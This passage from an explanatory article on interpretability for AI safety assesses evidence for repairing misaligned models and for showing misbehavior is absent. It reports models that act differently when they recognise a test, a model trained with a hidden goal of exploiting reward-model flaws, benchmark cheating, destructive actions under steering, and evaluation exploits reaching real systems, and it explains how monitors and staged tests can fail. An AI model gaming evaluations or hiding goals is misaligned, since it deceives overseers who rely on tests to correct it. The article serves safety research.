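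These concerns are part of why Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted toward safety work that could produce results within 6 to 18 months. Its earlier priority was to explain models completely, using methods such as attribution graphs. Anthropic now runs monitors in production based on tools that translate internal activity into text. Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be the main defense.

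A translation of activations into words can be fluent and wrong. *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of notes on Claude Mythos Preview, describes an early tool of this kind, a version of the model trained to summarize its own activations. The tool may invent content, so Anthropic treats a concept as well supported only if it comes up consistently at different points in the text. This helps against random inventions, but a consistent bias would pass the same check. Comparing the summaries with the effects of changing the activations would be a stronger test.

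The British government's AI Security Institute is similarly cautious about monitoring in general. Its *Technical primer* (2026), published in December, says that researchers poorly understand how well many techniques work and where they fail, and that some of the most useful ones could degrade as AI develops.

### Evidence for a repair

A fix needs a large total effect, because the network's self-repair can cancel its direct effect. It also has to last, since developers keep training their models and customers may fine-tune them.

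Steering against the toxic persona meets the first requirement, since OpenAI measured the model's final answers. But a permanent version would have a serious drawback if it left up to 10 percent of answers incoherent. It might also stop working after more training if the persona came to depend on a different direction.

Wang and colleagues found an easier repair than steering. They fine-tuned a model that insecure code had made misaligned on secure code instead. After 35 small training steps, its misalignment score fell to 0.1 percent, which came from a single ambiguous answer. Fine-tuning on correct health advice worked nearly as well, leaving a score of 0.5 percent.

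However, the model repaired with secure code was less likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with health advice. The researchers suggest that the health advice mainly suppressed the broader misbehavior, while the secure code reversed more of the original training. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of misbehavior had still not returned to their normal level after 180 steps.

This leaves open how durable the repair is. A developer could test this by training the repaired model and the original GPT-4o on the same small amount of insecure code. If the repaired model became malicious sooner, the earlier training must have had a lasting effect that the misalignment score didn't detect.

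Marks and colleagues' audit shows that teams could find a model's hidden goal, but removing one is a different problem. Ablating the features that represent flaws in reward models might have little effect if the model had also learned to add chocolate to recipes by habit. A convincing repair would have to stop the model from exploiting all 52 flaws, including the five it was never trained to exploit, and keep working after further training.

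The repair for evaluation awareness would be to make the model behave the same way whether or not it recognizes a test. cheema calls this evaluation invariance, and Anthropic already asks for it in its published principles for Claude. Permanently suppressing awareness wouldn't achieve this, and it could make a released model less safe, because suppression sometimes revealed worse behavior in Sonnet 4.5. A better measure of success would be the gap peralice found between the rates of cheating with and without the benchmark line. The repair would have worked on that task if the gap disappeared and both rates were low.

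Steering a model along a direction can also have effects that the direction's label wouldn't predict. In Claude Mythos Preview, strengthening directions associated with positive emotions increased destructive actions, and strengthening those associated with negative emotions reduced them.

### Evidence that a behavior is absent

Assurance is the most demanding of the three uses because it depends on failing to find something. If two internal signals each let a model recognize a test, either can back up the other, as attention heads can. A researcher would then have to suppress both at once to reveal any misbehavior that the model's awareness of the test was preventing.

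The experiments on Sonnet 4.5 are a good start because they changed the model's awareness of being tested within scenarios that tempted it to misbehave. They found misbehavior, which showed that one favorable test score was unreliable. If the model's behavior had not changed, the result would have been much harder to interpret. To support an assurance of safety, a researcher would need to suppress several signals together, vary the scenarios, and show that the method can reveal test-dependent behavior when it exists.

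The last step requires models with a known problem. Hua and colleagues trained models to act differently during evaluations. A suppression method should make such a model behave in a test as it does in real use. If the method fails on a problem that was planted deliberately, its failure to find a natural one is only weak evidence that none exists.

Marks and colleagues' audit provides the same kind of check for hidden goals, but on a very small scale. Even if the three successful teams were representative, three successes out of three are compatible with a true success rate as low as 37 percent, since 0.37³ is about 0.05. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a new model has a hidden goal, and a team with that success rate finds nothing. If auditors never raise false alarms, the chance falls only to

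(0.10 × 0.63) / (0.10 × 0.63 + 0.90) = 6.5 percent

With a success rate of 90 percent, it would fall to 1.1 percent. Repeating the game with many models, including some without a hidden goal, would show which figure is closer to the truth. Natural goals might also be harder to find than planted ones, especially if no training documents describe them.

The persona feature offers even less assurance. If its activity doesn't rise after fine-tuning, the developer has some evidence against this kind of misalignment. But other features can also produce misbehavior, and the sarcasm feature caused factual errors that the toxic persona did not. Wang and colleagues say their results don't show that light fine-tuning can fix every misaligned behavior. They also leave open how well the approach would find unanticipated causes of misbehavior.

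Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows how a company combines evidence like this. One of its main claims is that a model is very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects its behavior generally and that Anthropic doesn't know about. The report supports this with experience from earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, an analysis of how the company trained its current models, and alignment assessments of those models. One limitation it lists is that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

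Using several kinds of evidence is sensible, but their failures may be related. If two tests each miss a problem one time in ten and their errors are independent, both will miss it one time in a hundred. But if both rely on the model taking a staged scenario to be real, a model that recognizes the scenario could pass both, and the chance that both miss the problem could still be one in ten.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, includes false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of these methods. Lin and Liu propose that research papers state the assumptions behind their causal claims, and doing the same for safety claims would help. A developer could list which signals it suppressed, separately and together, and which planted problems the same test had found.

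Evidence from real use also matters, because it doesn't depend on staged scenarios. In September, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk that misalignment will cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures about its models' behavior in cybersecurity evaluations. Some exploits from those tests had reached real people and systems.
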